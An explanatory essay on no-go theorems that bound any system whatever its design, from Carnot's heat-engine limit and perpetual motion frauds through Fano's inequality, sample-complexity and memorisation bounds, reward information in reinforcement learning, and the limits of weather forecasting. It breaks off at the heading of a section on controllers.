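# Can no-go theorems about information, control and resources bound learned systems whatever their architecture?

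## Why does the ban on perpetual motion hold for every machine?

A no-go theorem is a proof that no system of a given class can achieve a given result under given premises. A famous example comes from thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, whose laws imply that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. An examiner who accepts those laws can reject a design for such a machine without finding out which gear or magnet is at fault.

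Most current AI systems are learned systems, which engineers fit to data or reward instead of writing their behaviour by hand. Even the makers of a large neural network understand its inner workings poorly, and developers replace one design with the next within months. A limit that applies to only one design is therefore useful only briefly. An architecture-independent limit is true of every system with given inputs, outputs and resources, whatever its internal design or training. It would hold for systems whose inner workings nobody has examined and for systems nobody has built yet. The ban on perpetual motion is a limit of this kind that physicists have understood for a long time, and studying it closely makes it easier to judge whether such limits exist for learned systems and how much they restrict them.

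### Rejecting a machine unread

Physicists classify perpetual motion machines by the law each would break. A machine of the first kind would produce work without taking in energy, which violates the conservation of energy. A machine of the second kind would conserve energy but violate the second law of thermodynamics. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) gives the usual definition of the second kind as a device that operates in a cycle, receives heat from a single reservoir and produces a net amount of work. (A reservoir is a body so large that its temperature hardly changes when heat enters or leaves it.) A ship with such an engine could run on heat drawn from the sea and would need no fuel.

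The best-documented perpetual motion machine of the first kind was a fraud. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, describes how Johann Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus, exhibited wheels that he said gravity alone kept turning. His wheel at Kassel was 12 feet across, and waxed linen hid the mechanism. In 1717–18 his patron, Prince Karl of Hesse-Kassel, had the room sealed for several weeks, and the wheel was turning rapidly when the seals were removed. Gottfried Leibniz thought the invention valuable, and Willem 's Gravesande, professor of mathematics and astronomy at Leiden, wrote to Newton that no external power turned it.

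John Desaguliers, curator of experiments at the Royal Society in London, replied in 1721 with an argument that didn't depend on seeing behind the linen. A device moved only by gravity must keep lowering its centre of mass to go on turning against friction. But after a full revolution, every weight is back at its starting height and has lost on the way up all the speed it gained on the way down. This is true whatever path the weights take, so rearranging them doesn't help. Some years later, Orffyreus's maid ran away and revealed that she, Orffyreus and members of his family had turned the wheels from the next room.

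On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to reject certain submissions unread. The minute of that day mentions only squaring the circle, which means constructing, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle. According to *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005), the ban also covered the trisection of the angle and perpetual motion. A paper by La Frainaye, a valet of the duke of Orléans, prompted the decision. Using his own definition of the square root, he put π at 256/81, or about 3.1605. Archimedes had proved that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, or about 3.1408 and 3.1429, so La Frainaye's value was wrong whatever his reasoning. The academician François Nicole had compiled tables of very close bounds on π so that his colleagues could dismiss a claimed value by looking it up.

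The Academy was right about circle-squaring, but it did not have the proof. Its published reasons concern that problem and rest largely on experience. It had refuted papers for more than seventy years without persuading anyone, and Jacob counts over three hundred submissions since 1686. The only mathematical results it could cite were Gregory's and Newton's on a related problem. Ferdinand Lindemann settled the matter in 1882 by proving that π is not the root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The ban on perpetual motion also came before a general justification was available. Desaguliers had dealt with gravity-driven wheels, but the general laws of energy and heat came only in the nineteenth century.

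### Carnot's argument

Steam engines were already widespread in 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot published *Réflexions sur la puissance motrice du feu*, which examined how much motive power heat can produce. He relied on the theory of his day, which treated heat as a fluid. Physicists later abandoned that theory but kept his argument, using the second law of thermodynamics as its premise.

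A heat engine takes heat from a hot reservoir, turns part of it into work and discards the rest into a cold one. Its efficiency is the work it delivers divided by the heat it takes in. An engine is reversible if it can also run backwards with every flow exactly reversed, so that it consumes work and pumps heat from cold to hot. Friction keeps real engines from being fully reversible, but running them more slowly and smoothing their parts brings them closer.

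Take a hot reservoir at 600 kelvin (327 °C), a cold one at 300 kelvin (27 °C), and a reversible engine R that turns half of its heat into work. Now an inventor arrives with an engine X, of secret design, and claims 60 per cent between the same two reservoirs. Let X drive R backwards:

| | Heat taken from hot reservoir | Heat given to cold reservoir | Work delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, forwards | 100 J | 40 J | 60 J |
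| R, backwards | −100 J | −50 J | −50 J |
| Both together | 0 J | −10 J | 10 J |

X takes 100 joules from the hot reservoir and R puts 100 joules back, so the hot reservoir has no net change over a full cycle. R needs only 50 of the 60 joules of work that X supplies. The remaining 10 joules come from heat lost by the cold reservoir. Together, X and R form a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, which draws heat from one source and turns all of it into work. The pair conserves energy, so conservation of energy alone does not rule it out. The second law does, so if that law holds, X does not do what the inventor claims.

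The same reasoning applies to any engine even slightly more efficient than R. It also applies to two reversible engines, because either can take either role. All reversible engines between the same two temperatures must therefore be equally efficient, so their efficiency can depend only on those temperatures.

A further step gives the formula. Write q(Th, Tc) for the heat that a reversible engine discards, as a fraction of the heat it takes in. Two reversible engines in series, with the second taking in what the first discards at some middle temperature Tm, amount to one reversible engine across the whole range. Hence q(Th, Tc) = q(Th, Tm) × q(Tm, Tc), whatever Tm may be. A function behaves in this way only if it is a ratio g(Tc)/g(Th), and the Kelvin scale defines temperature so that g(T) is simply T. The discarded fraction is therefore Tc/Th, and no engine can exceed the efficiency

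1 − Tc/Th.

For the reservoirs above this is 1 − 300/600, or 50 per cent. Nothing in the formula refers to steam, pistons or workmanship.

### What crosses the boundary

Carnot's result is general because its proof adds up only the heat that enters, the heat that leaves and the work that leaves through an imaginary closed surface around the engine. The proof doesn't need to account for what is inside because the engine works in a cycle. At the end of the cycle it has returned to its starting state, so it cannot have produced the work by using something up.

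The argument fails without the cycle. *Reasoning and Logical-Proofs of the Fundamental Laws* (2023) gives the example of a wristwatch that runs for five to ten years on one battery, which looks like perpetual motion to someone who cannot see the battery. A supposed machine of the second kind may likewise contain a hidden stock of cold material. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* points out that a fixed amount of a very cold substance can yield a great deal of work without violating thermodynamics. A test of several weeks in a sealed room cannot rule out a store that lasts for several months. It also could not expose Orffyreus, whose helpers were outside the sealed room, on the other side of the wall.

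An inspector who sees a machine that seems to run without drawing on anything can therefore conclude that something is coming in from outside or that something inside is running down. The inspector still has to examine the machine to find out which it is, and where.

Albert Einstein distinguished constructive theories from principle theories in *What Is the Theory of Relativity?* (1919), an article for *The Times* of London, and gave thermodynamics as his example of a principle theory. A constructive theory builds up complex phenomena from simple assumed parts, as the kinetic theory of gases explains heat and diffusion by the movements of molecules. A principle theory starts from a general fact established by experience, which for thermodynamics is the impossibility of perpetual motion, and derives conditions that every process must satisfy. Einstein credited constructive theories with completeness,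 adaptability and clearness, and principle theories with logical perfection and secure foundations.

Theories of principle are secure, but the *Introduction to Volume 7* of Einstein's papers notes that they give only a general restriction on possible physical processes. An engineer cannot learn from Carnot's formula how to build a good engine or why a bad one wastes heat. A constructive account of one engine explains both, but the engineer must redo it for the next engine. Similarly, a constructive theory of a learned system would explain how that particular network arrives at its outputs, whereas a theory of principle would restrict what any network could do with the same inputs.

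A principle may still have a constructive foundation. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* reports an informal argument by Nikita Markaryan that the laws of motion rule out a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, provided the machine is defined properly. Carnot's limit would then cover the same machines as before, but its premise would be the underlying mechanics instead of a fact about heat.

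### A limit that belonged to one design

Computer science has a well-known limit of the opposite sort. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about an early type of neural network. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its most familiar limit is that it cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

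The proof uses a and b for the weights and t for the threshold. For inputs 0 and 0 the output must be 0, so t ≥ 0. For 1 and 0 it must be 1, so a > t, and for 0 and 1 it must be 1, so b > t. Adding the last two gives a + b > 2t, and 2t ≥ t because t is not negative, so a + b > t. But for 1 and 1 the output must be 0, which requires a + b ≤ t. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions, so no training method or amount of data can produce one.

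Adding one more layer lets the network compute exclusive-or without error. One unit outputs 1 when the two inputs add up to more than 0.5, and another does so when they add up to more than 1.5. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 when the difference is more than 0.5.

The 1969 theorem is still correct. Its proof is at least as strong as Carnot's, and arguably stronger, since it needs no law of physics. But its premises describe the inside of the system (one layer, weighted sums and a threshold), and an engineer can change each of these. Carnot's limit depends only on the temperatures of the reservoirs, which are not part of the engine, so redesigning the engine does not change the limit.

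### Counting bits

For a system that learns, predicts or controls, information is often what matters at the boundary, and a theorem about it needs a unit as definite as the joule. Claude Shannon supplied one in 1948. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits because the outcome is easier to predict, and if the coin has two heads, the entropy is zero.

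Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose that somebody tosses a fair coin behind a screen and a sensor reports the result, correctly nine times in ten for heads and tails alike. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit. After it, one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits. The report therefore carries about 0.53 bits about the coin. A sensor that is right half the time carries nothing. One that is always wrong carries a full bit, since the listener need only reverse it; mutual information measures dependence between two variables and not the truth of a message.

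(Physicists connect this entropy with that of thermodynamics through Maxwell's demon, an imagined sorter of molecules, and Landauer's limit, the least heat that erasing a bit must release.)

The coin example gives a small no-go theorem. A guesser who has only the sensor's report can name the result correctly at most 90 per cent of the time, whether the guesser is a child, a lookup table or a neural network of any size. Whichever report arrives, the likelier face has a probability of 0.9, and no computation on the report can add to the 0.53 bits it carries about the result. Like Carnot's argument, this proof depends only on what crosses the system's boundary.

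### What a no-go result can rest on

Carnot's limit and the coin limit have the same form, but they would fail under different conditions. Carnot's limit rests on a physical law, the second law of thermodynamics, which has survived every serious test but could in principle be refuted by an experiment.

The coin limit rests on probability. A similar limit on file compression rests on counting alone, so it doesn't depend on any experiment. There are 1,024 ten-bit files and only 1,023 shorter files, including the empty one. No compression program can therefore shorten every ten-bit file and still recover each of them, because at least two would share a shortened version.

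Some results in computer science depend instead on a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely tested claim that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. For example, nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor very large numbers, and much of today's encryption relies on there being none. A theorem may show that a certain learner could exist only if such a method did. The conclusion that the learner is impossible would no longer follow if someone found one.

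Lastly, a ban can rest on logic alone, as with Lindemann's proof that nobody can square the circle with compass and straightedge. Such a proof is final for the class of methods it describes, but that class may be narrower than it sounds. In the 1760s a former hospital steward named Cothenet sent the Paris Academy a solution that used two toothed wheels rolling on each other. The academician Edme Jeaurat answered that a mechanical method can give only a mechanical result, which was not what the problem required. He was right about the problem, but someone who only wants a square of the right area, to whatever accuracy a workshop can use, can still use the wheels.

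Even a proof from logic or counting depends on an empirical premise when someone applies it to a real machine. The arithmetic of the coin is beyond dispute, but the premise that the guesser gets information about the coin only from the sensor's report would be false if the guesser could see the coin reflected in a window.

### Four questions for any such theorem

Carnot's formula, 1 − Tc/Th, limits the efficiency of machines that turn heat into work in a cycle between two reservoirs. It doesn't apply to fuel cells, which turn chemical energy into work and can do so with all their parts at one temperature, where the formula would allow no work. The second law limits fuel cells too, but that limit is calculated differently.

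Carnot's theorem assumes that the second law holds and that the machine exchanges nothing with its surroundings except the two flows of heat and the work. Physicists have already tested the second law, so nobody has to test it again for each new machine. Whether there are other exchanges has to be checked for each machine, and this was the check that failed at Kassel.

A bound's slack is the distance between what it permits and what real systems achieve. For a heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin, conservation of energy caps efficiency at 100 per cent, and Carnot's limit caps it at 50. If a real engine reaches 35 per cent, the energy bound leaves 65 points of slack and Carnot's leaves 15, so an engineer learns far more from Carnot's limit about how much improvement is still possible. A true bound with enormous slack may rule out nothing that anyone was likely to build.

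Before he saw the wheel at Kassel, 's Gravesande worked through an example of what becomes possible if a premise of the ban fails. Many natural philosophers followed Descartes in holding that bodies conserve the product of mass and speed. The speed of a falling body grows with the square root of the height, so a fall of 4 feet gives only twice the speed of a fall of 1 foot. As Jenkins explains, 's Gravesande imagined a weight descending 4 feet in four separate drops and handing over one unit of motion at each. Raising it again would take only two units, leaving two to overcome friction and do work for ever. The reasoning was valid, but he then measured the dents that falling weights leave in wax or soft clay and found that the effect grows in proportion to the height, and so to the square of the speed. By that measure, the four drops yield four units and raising the weight takes all four,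 and in 1722 he withdrew the argument. He did not give up on Orffyreus, and supposed for the rest of his life that the wheel probably used some new force of nature, which amounts to denying Desaguliers's premise that gravity acted alone.

Max Planck drew the same connection for the second law, in a passage that *Realization of Maxwell's Hypothesis* quotes. He wrote that if any phenomenon contradicted a legitimate conclusion from the law, engineers could use that phenomenon to build the engine the law forbids, which would be the most profitable ever made. He left the question of whether the law holds to be settled by experience.

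## What can no learner do without enough data or memory?

Most learners face far more possibilities than the two in the coin example. An inequality proved by the information theorist Robert Fano extends the coin limit to any number of possibilities. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) describes it as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving "algorithm-independent impossibility results" and arguably still the most versatile.

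### Fano's inequality

Suppose that exactly one of M hypotheses is true, that all M are equally likely at the outset, and that a learner must name the true one from data carrying I bits of mutual information about it. Then, however the learner works,

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

The term log₂ M is the learner's uncertainty before it sees any data. With 1,048,576 hypotheses, that is 20 bits. If the data carry 5 bits, the error rate is at least 1 − 6/20, or 70 per cent.

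The proof bounds the uncertainty about the truth that remains after the learner has answered. The answer depends on the truth only through the data, so it removes at most I bits, and at least log₂ M − I bits remain. Suppose a referee who knows the truth wants to tell it to someone who has heard the learner's answer. The referee needs at most one bit to say whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e (the error rate), the referee must also identify the truth, which takes at most log₂ M bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + e log₂ M bits. Together, the two bounds give log₂ M − I ≤ 1 + e log₂ M, which rearranges into Fano's inequality.

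A learner's error rate can depend on how the data convey five bits of information. If the hypotheses are numbered in binary and the data always reveal only the first five digits of the true number, 32,768 candidates remain and the learner is wrong 99.997 per cent of the time. Data that reveal the whole number a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise also carry five bits on average, but the learner is then wrong only 75 per cent of the time. The floor of 70 per cent is close to the error rate with the all-or-nothing data and far below the rate with the five digits.

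Fano's inequality also limits learners that estimate a quantity instead of choosing from a list. Scarlett and Cevher give the example of a long vector with a single non-zero entry. If the vector has 524,288 entries and the non-zero one is either +ε or −ε, there are again 1,048,576 possibilities. An accurate enough estimate would identify the true vector, so if the inequality rules out reliably guessing the vector, it also rules out estimating it that accurately.

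When each observation carries little information, the inequality gives a minimum number of observations. A learner choosing among 1,048,576 (2^20) hypotheses needs at least 17 bits of information to get its error rate down to 10 per cent, because 1 − (17 + 1)/20 = 0.1. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 0.53 bits if it is right nine times in ten. The learner therefore needs at least 33 such answers, even if it chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

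### How many examples?

Learning theory gives a minimum number of labelled examples that a learner needs. This number depends on how varied the possible rules are, which researchers measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of rules shatters a set of input points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, the class contains a rule that produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For single-layer perceptrons with n inputs, it is n + 1. With two inputs, they can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four. For example, they cannot produce the exclusive-or labelling of four points.

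Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1988), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, considered learners that must succeed whichever rule in the class is true and however often each input occurs. Success means that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the learner's error rate on new inputs is at most ε, for some ε no greater than 1/8. If the class has a VC dimension of at least 2, every such learner needs at least

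(VC dimension − 1)/(32ε)

examples. If the true rule could be any perceptron with 10,000 inputs and the target is an error rate of 1 per cent, that comes to 10,000/0.32, or 31,250 examples.

The proof constructs a situation that is hard for every learner. It uses a set of 10,001 inputs that the class shatters. One input turns up 92 per cent of the time, and the other 10,000 share the remaining 8 per cent equally. Among 31,250 examples, only about 2,500 will be rare inputs, so the learner will never see about 7,500 of the rare inputs. Because the class shatters the set, every pattern of labels on those unseen inputs is consistent with the examples. Averaged over the possible rules, the learner gets half of them wrong. Its average error rate is then about 3,750/10,000 × 8 per cent, or 3 per cent, which is three times the target. For at least one rule, the learner's error rate must be at least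 as high as this average.

The bound covers every algorithm because an unseen label in this construction is like a coin toss, so no computation on the other labels helps to predict it. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues note that the bound holds even for learners that have infinite computing power and for learners that answer with a rule from outside the class. It also holds for learners that use random numbers. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) later improved the coefficient by a factor of 8/3, which raises the figure for the perceptrons to about 83,000 examples.

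For worst cases of this kind, the bound is nearly tight. Ignoring constants, learners that always output a rule from the class that fits all their examples need at most about ln(1/ε) times the minimum number of examples. On real data the bound can be much looser, because inputs are seldom as unhelpful as possible.

People can also misapply the theorem by using the VC dimension of the learner instead of that of the class from which the true rule comes. A neural network with billions of weights can fit an enormous variety of rules, but if the true rule comes from a small class, the theorem permits the network to learn it from few examples. Whether a learner with enough examples can find the rule in feasible computing time is a separate question with its own no-go results.

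### What a memory can hold

A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, so it can hold at most b bits of information about anything. The same counting argument limits file compression. A model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can therefore hold at most 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) of information about its training data.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much of that space training fills by training GPT-type models on uniformly random data. Such data contain no patterns to generalise from, so any success in predicting them has to come from memory. As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For the billion-parameter model, that would be 450 megabytes out of 2 gigabytes.

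Other measurements give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the figure at about 0.8 bits for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. These figures describe particular models and training methods. A better method might exceed them all, but no method can store more than 16 bits in a 16-bit parameter. This counting bound is four to twenty times higher than the measured figures.

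The counting bound sets a minimum number of bits but not a minimum number of parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* cites a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that, up to logarithmic factors, √N parameters are enough to memorise one label for each of N sequences. A million labels would need only about a thousand parameters. But a million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so each parameter would have to hold about a thousand bits, far more than the 16 or 32 that engineers usually allow.

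Storage limits matter most for facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as dates of birth. A multiplication table of any size takes little space, because a short program can generate it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata in 100 passes through the data. A smaller model can still answer questions about all of these facts if it can consult the database. Without access to it, a model with too little memory cannot answer every question correctly. Theorems about hallucination address whether such a model must then make false statements or can admit ignorance instead.

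### One bit per episode

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. The model attempts a task (an episode), a grader marks the attempt pass or fail, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. The mark has two possible values, so it conveys at most one bit. 10,000 episodes therefore convey at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, which is about 200 words of plain text.

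The actual amount is often much smaller. A mark carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model passes one attempt in a thousand, the entropy of the mark is about 0.011 bits, and 10,000 episodes convey at most 114 bits. A combination lock with 1,048,576 settings is an extreme case. By Fano's inequality, finding the right setting nine times out of ten takes at least 17 pass/fail answers. Someone who could ask about one binary digit at a time would need 20. But the lock only opens or stays shut, so each failure eliminates a single setting, and the search takes about half a million attempts on average.

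The budget assumes that the mark is the only source of information about the task in an episode. If the model also sees error messages, an opponent's moves or a written critique, these can convey many more bits, and the calculation has to include them.

A small budget of information can produce a large change in behaviour. Picking out a behaviour that already has probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose a pretrained model answers a certain kind of question in French one time in sixteen. Making it always answer in French takes 4 bits, yet changes nearly every word of its output. The model learned French vocabulary and grammar from the pretraining text, so the reward only has to select them.

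By contrast, the same model would need at least 6,000 episodes to learn a random password of 1,000 characters, each drawn from an alphabet of 64. Pretraining has not made that password more likely than any other, so the model needs all 6,000 bits. Counting reward bits can therefore show that a training run was too short to teach a lot of arbitrary detail, but not that it was too short to turn a cooperative model hostile if pretraining has made both behaviours likely.

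### Can a model exceed its training data?

The proof of Fano's inequality relied on the fact that an answer computed from data carries no more information about the truth than the data do. This is the data processing inequality. If a variable V influences some data Y, and a system computes its output Z from Y without any other access to V, then

I(V; Z) ≤ I(V; Y).

Z adds no information about V once Y is known, so Y and Z together carry exactly I(V; Y) bits about V. Z alone cannot carry more than the pair, so I(V; Z) ≤ I(V; Y).

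A model can be better than the people who produced its training data, although the inequality is sometimes taken to rule this out. Suppose that three sensors report on the same coin toss and that each is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Someone who goes with the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. The inequality still holds, because the three reports together carry more information than any one of them. A model that learns from many fallible writers can benefit in the same way.

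Games are a more serious counterexample. DeepMind's program AlphaZero was given the rules of chess and Go but no human games, and it reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position. The best moves therefore have zero entropy given the rules, so by Shannon's measure a perfect player has no information that the rulebook lacks. Yet most people would agree that AlphaZero learned something.

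*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces this puzzle to the assumption in Shannon's theory that the observer has unlimited computing power. For an observer who could play out every possible game of chess at once, the best moves would carry no new information. In a simpler example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so by Shannon's measure the primes add no information once the product is known. But someone who cannot factor the product still learns something when told the primes.

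The paper proposes epiplexity as a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It counts the structure such an observer could find and excludes whatever looks random to that observer. For instance, a pseudorandom number generator can expand a 256-bit seed into a billion digits. An observer with unlimited computing power would find at most 256 bits of information in those digits, but a limited observer would see noise with almost nothing to learn, so their epiplexity is low. Records of games between strong players also look unpredictable, but they contain patterns that a limited observer can learn and use, and a computer can generate such records from the rules alone. The paper reports that its practical estimates of epiplexity track how well models perform after training on different data. This is evidence that the measure is useful, but it is not a new no-go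 theorem.

The data processing inequality always holds, but it limits only what a model can know about questions that its data and other inputs leave open. For example, no amount of computation on old text reveals the result of a later coin toss. A proof, a chess strategy or the factors of a number follow from information the model already has, so computing time is the limit in these cases.

### No free lunch

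In the proof of the sample bound, a learner did no better than chance on inputs it had not seen, because every pattern of labels was possible there. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 applies this reasoning to all learning problems. For example, a rule with three yes-or-no inputs covers eight cases. If a learner has seen the labels of six, there are four possible ways to label the other two. If all four are equally likely, every learner gets one of the two right on average. A learner that does better on some of the four does correspondingly worse on the others. Averaged over all possible rules, no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other learner or better than chance.

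The theorem is correct, but it assumes that all rules are equally likely. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) disputes that this describes the tasks people care about. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. The counting argument for file compression shows that fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. A rule drawn at random from all possible rules is therefore almost certain to look like noise. Real tasks rarely look like noise, because neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other and sentences follow a grammar. The paper argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it.

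This reply rests on observation, so it is only as strong as the evidence that future tasks will resemble past ones. Someone who deliberately chooses tasks that a given learner will fail is not choosing typical tasks. But the no-free-lunch theorem places very little limit on what learned systems will do in practice, because its premise is false for almost every task they have been trained on.

Shane Legg showed in 2006, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, that a computable predictor that eventually predicts every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. So even if real tasks are simple in Kolmogorov's sense, a program much shorter than n cannot learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n.

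Anyone who has a predictor can construct a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. They run the predictor, write down the opposite of the bit it predicts next, and repeat this forever. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor plus a few lines of instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor of complexity 1,000 therefore fails on some sequence of complexity only slightly above 1,000.

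Simple learners can still predict some complex sequences. If a million random bits are repeated endlessly, the resulting sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a short program that looks for repetitions will predict it perfectly after the first round. Legg's result implies only that no short program can learn every sequence of that complexity. Large models take up billions of bits, so the theorem constrains them only weakly, and there is no particular reason to expect the sequence that defeats a given predictor to occur in nature.

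### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A forecaster who measures the state imprecisely cannot tell apart several starting states that lead to different futures, and no method of calculation restores the missing digits. If errors double every T days, a forecast stays within a given tolerance for

T × log₂(tolerance/initial error)

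days. Suppose that errors double every two days. A measurement that is a thousand times more precise allows for log₂ 1000, or about ten, further doublings, which adds about 20 days to the forecast. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20. Forecasts can reach as far ahead as anyone likes, but each additional two days requires twice the precision.

The situation may be worse for the atmosphere. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at small scales and then spread to larger ones, so a tiny error in a small eddy soon affects a whole weather system. Craig, in slides for a talk, contrasts this "real" butterfly effect with simple exponential growth and notes that under it, better starting data bring diminishing returns. Suppose that halving the initial error adds two days to a forecast, halving it again adds one day, the next halving adds half a day, and so on. Even a perfect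 measurement would then add no more than four days, a limit that no instrument or model could overcome.

Meteorologists have long put the limit of weather prediction at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. A more recent study, *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, supports a similar number. Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran the European weather centre's (ECMWF's) model many times from slightly different starting states and measured how quickly the runs diverged. They concluded that useful forecasts reached about 10 days ahead and that starting data ten times more accurate would extend this by up to 5 days. In one case, two runs that initially differed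 by only a tenth of the usual measurement error disagreed after 15 days about as much as two runs chosen at random.

Fano's inequality is a theorem, but the two-week limit is an estimate that researchers obtained by running models and assuming that the real atmosphere behaves the same way. In other simulations, the limit was 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

### A challenge to the two-week limit

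Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on past weather records to forecast the weather. They used 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the period the forecast had to match.

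After ten days, the forecasts from the adjusted starting states had 86 per cent less error than those from the original ones, and the reduction was never below 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the matching period to 32 days. The adjusted forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill until day 27.5 and remained measurably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33. No starting state should have done so well if small errors make all forecasts worthless after two weeks.

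But nobody could have made these forecasts in advance. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states using the same weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict, so the starting states contained information about the future. They report that the numbers they could adjust amounted to about 1.6 per cent of the numbers in the trajectory they were fitting. That is enough to hold a great deal of information about a month of weather, though too few to record it in full. They present the result as a proof that such starting states exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open problem.

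The adjusted states might be closer to the true state of the atmosphere, or they might compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. At day 4 the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent, and some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. Part of the gap may have come from converting the data, since Pangu-Weather takes fewer variables and one time step instead of two. Even so, much of the benefit seems to be specific to GraphCast.

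Vonich and Hakim offered two pieces of evidence that they had not merely found inputs that exploit quirks of the network. Running the adjustment ten times as long brought no appreciable further gain, which suggested a stable limit to the improvement. The adjustments also made physical sense on average, since they strengthened the tropical circulation in a way that agrees with independent evidence of a bias in the weather records.

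Vonich and Hakim's own later work weakened the case for a longer intrinsic limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's parameters separately for each forecast. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76 per cent, against 79 per cent for adjusting the starting state. Because the two changes work about equally well, the improvement from adjusting the starting state does not show that errors in it caused the forecast error. When they added a separate correction for each day, the reduction rose to 87 per cent, but this could mean only that more adjustable numbers fit the known outcome more closely. They now write that it is uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer intrinsic limit, and they ask where meaningful agreement ends and overfitting begins.

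Another reason for doubt is that current AI weather models do not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors on which the two-week limit depends. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports this for four recent models. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the models may be right and that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that the training data leave out fast and small-scale processes. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter steps, small errors grew more like they do in physical models, but forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days with the 1-hour step, compared with 9.3 days with the 24-hour step.

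Models trained on less detailed data can forecast better without violating the data processing inequality, which concerns the best possible forecaster, one that can always ignore detail it does not need. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found this in a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times better than networks trained on the full data. The networks trained on the full data also learned how errors in the fast variables spread, whereas the others learned only the average effect of those variables.

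Imprecise measurements still limit forecasters. When Vonich and Hakim made tiny changes to GraphCast's starting state, the resulting errors eventually doubled about once a day. At that rate, an error grows a millionfold in 20 days. Even if the atmosphere is predictable a month ahead in principle, forecasting that far would require knowing its present state far more precisely than anyone does now.

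An older impossibility claim about weather forecasting turned out to limit only one method, much as the theorem about single-layer perceptrons limited only one design. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's AI models do it with about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day closely resembling today and predict that the weather would develop as it did then. That method may well require so many records, because close matches for the whole atmosphere are extremely rare. Neural networks instead learn how the weather changes from one step to the next, and they can apply what they learn in one region to similar events in another.

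## How much can a controller achieve without information about what it controls?

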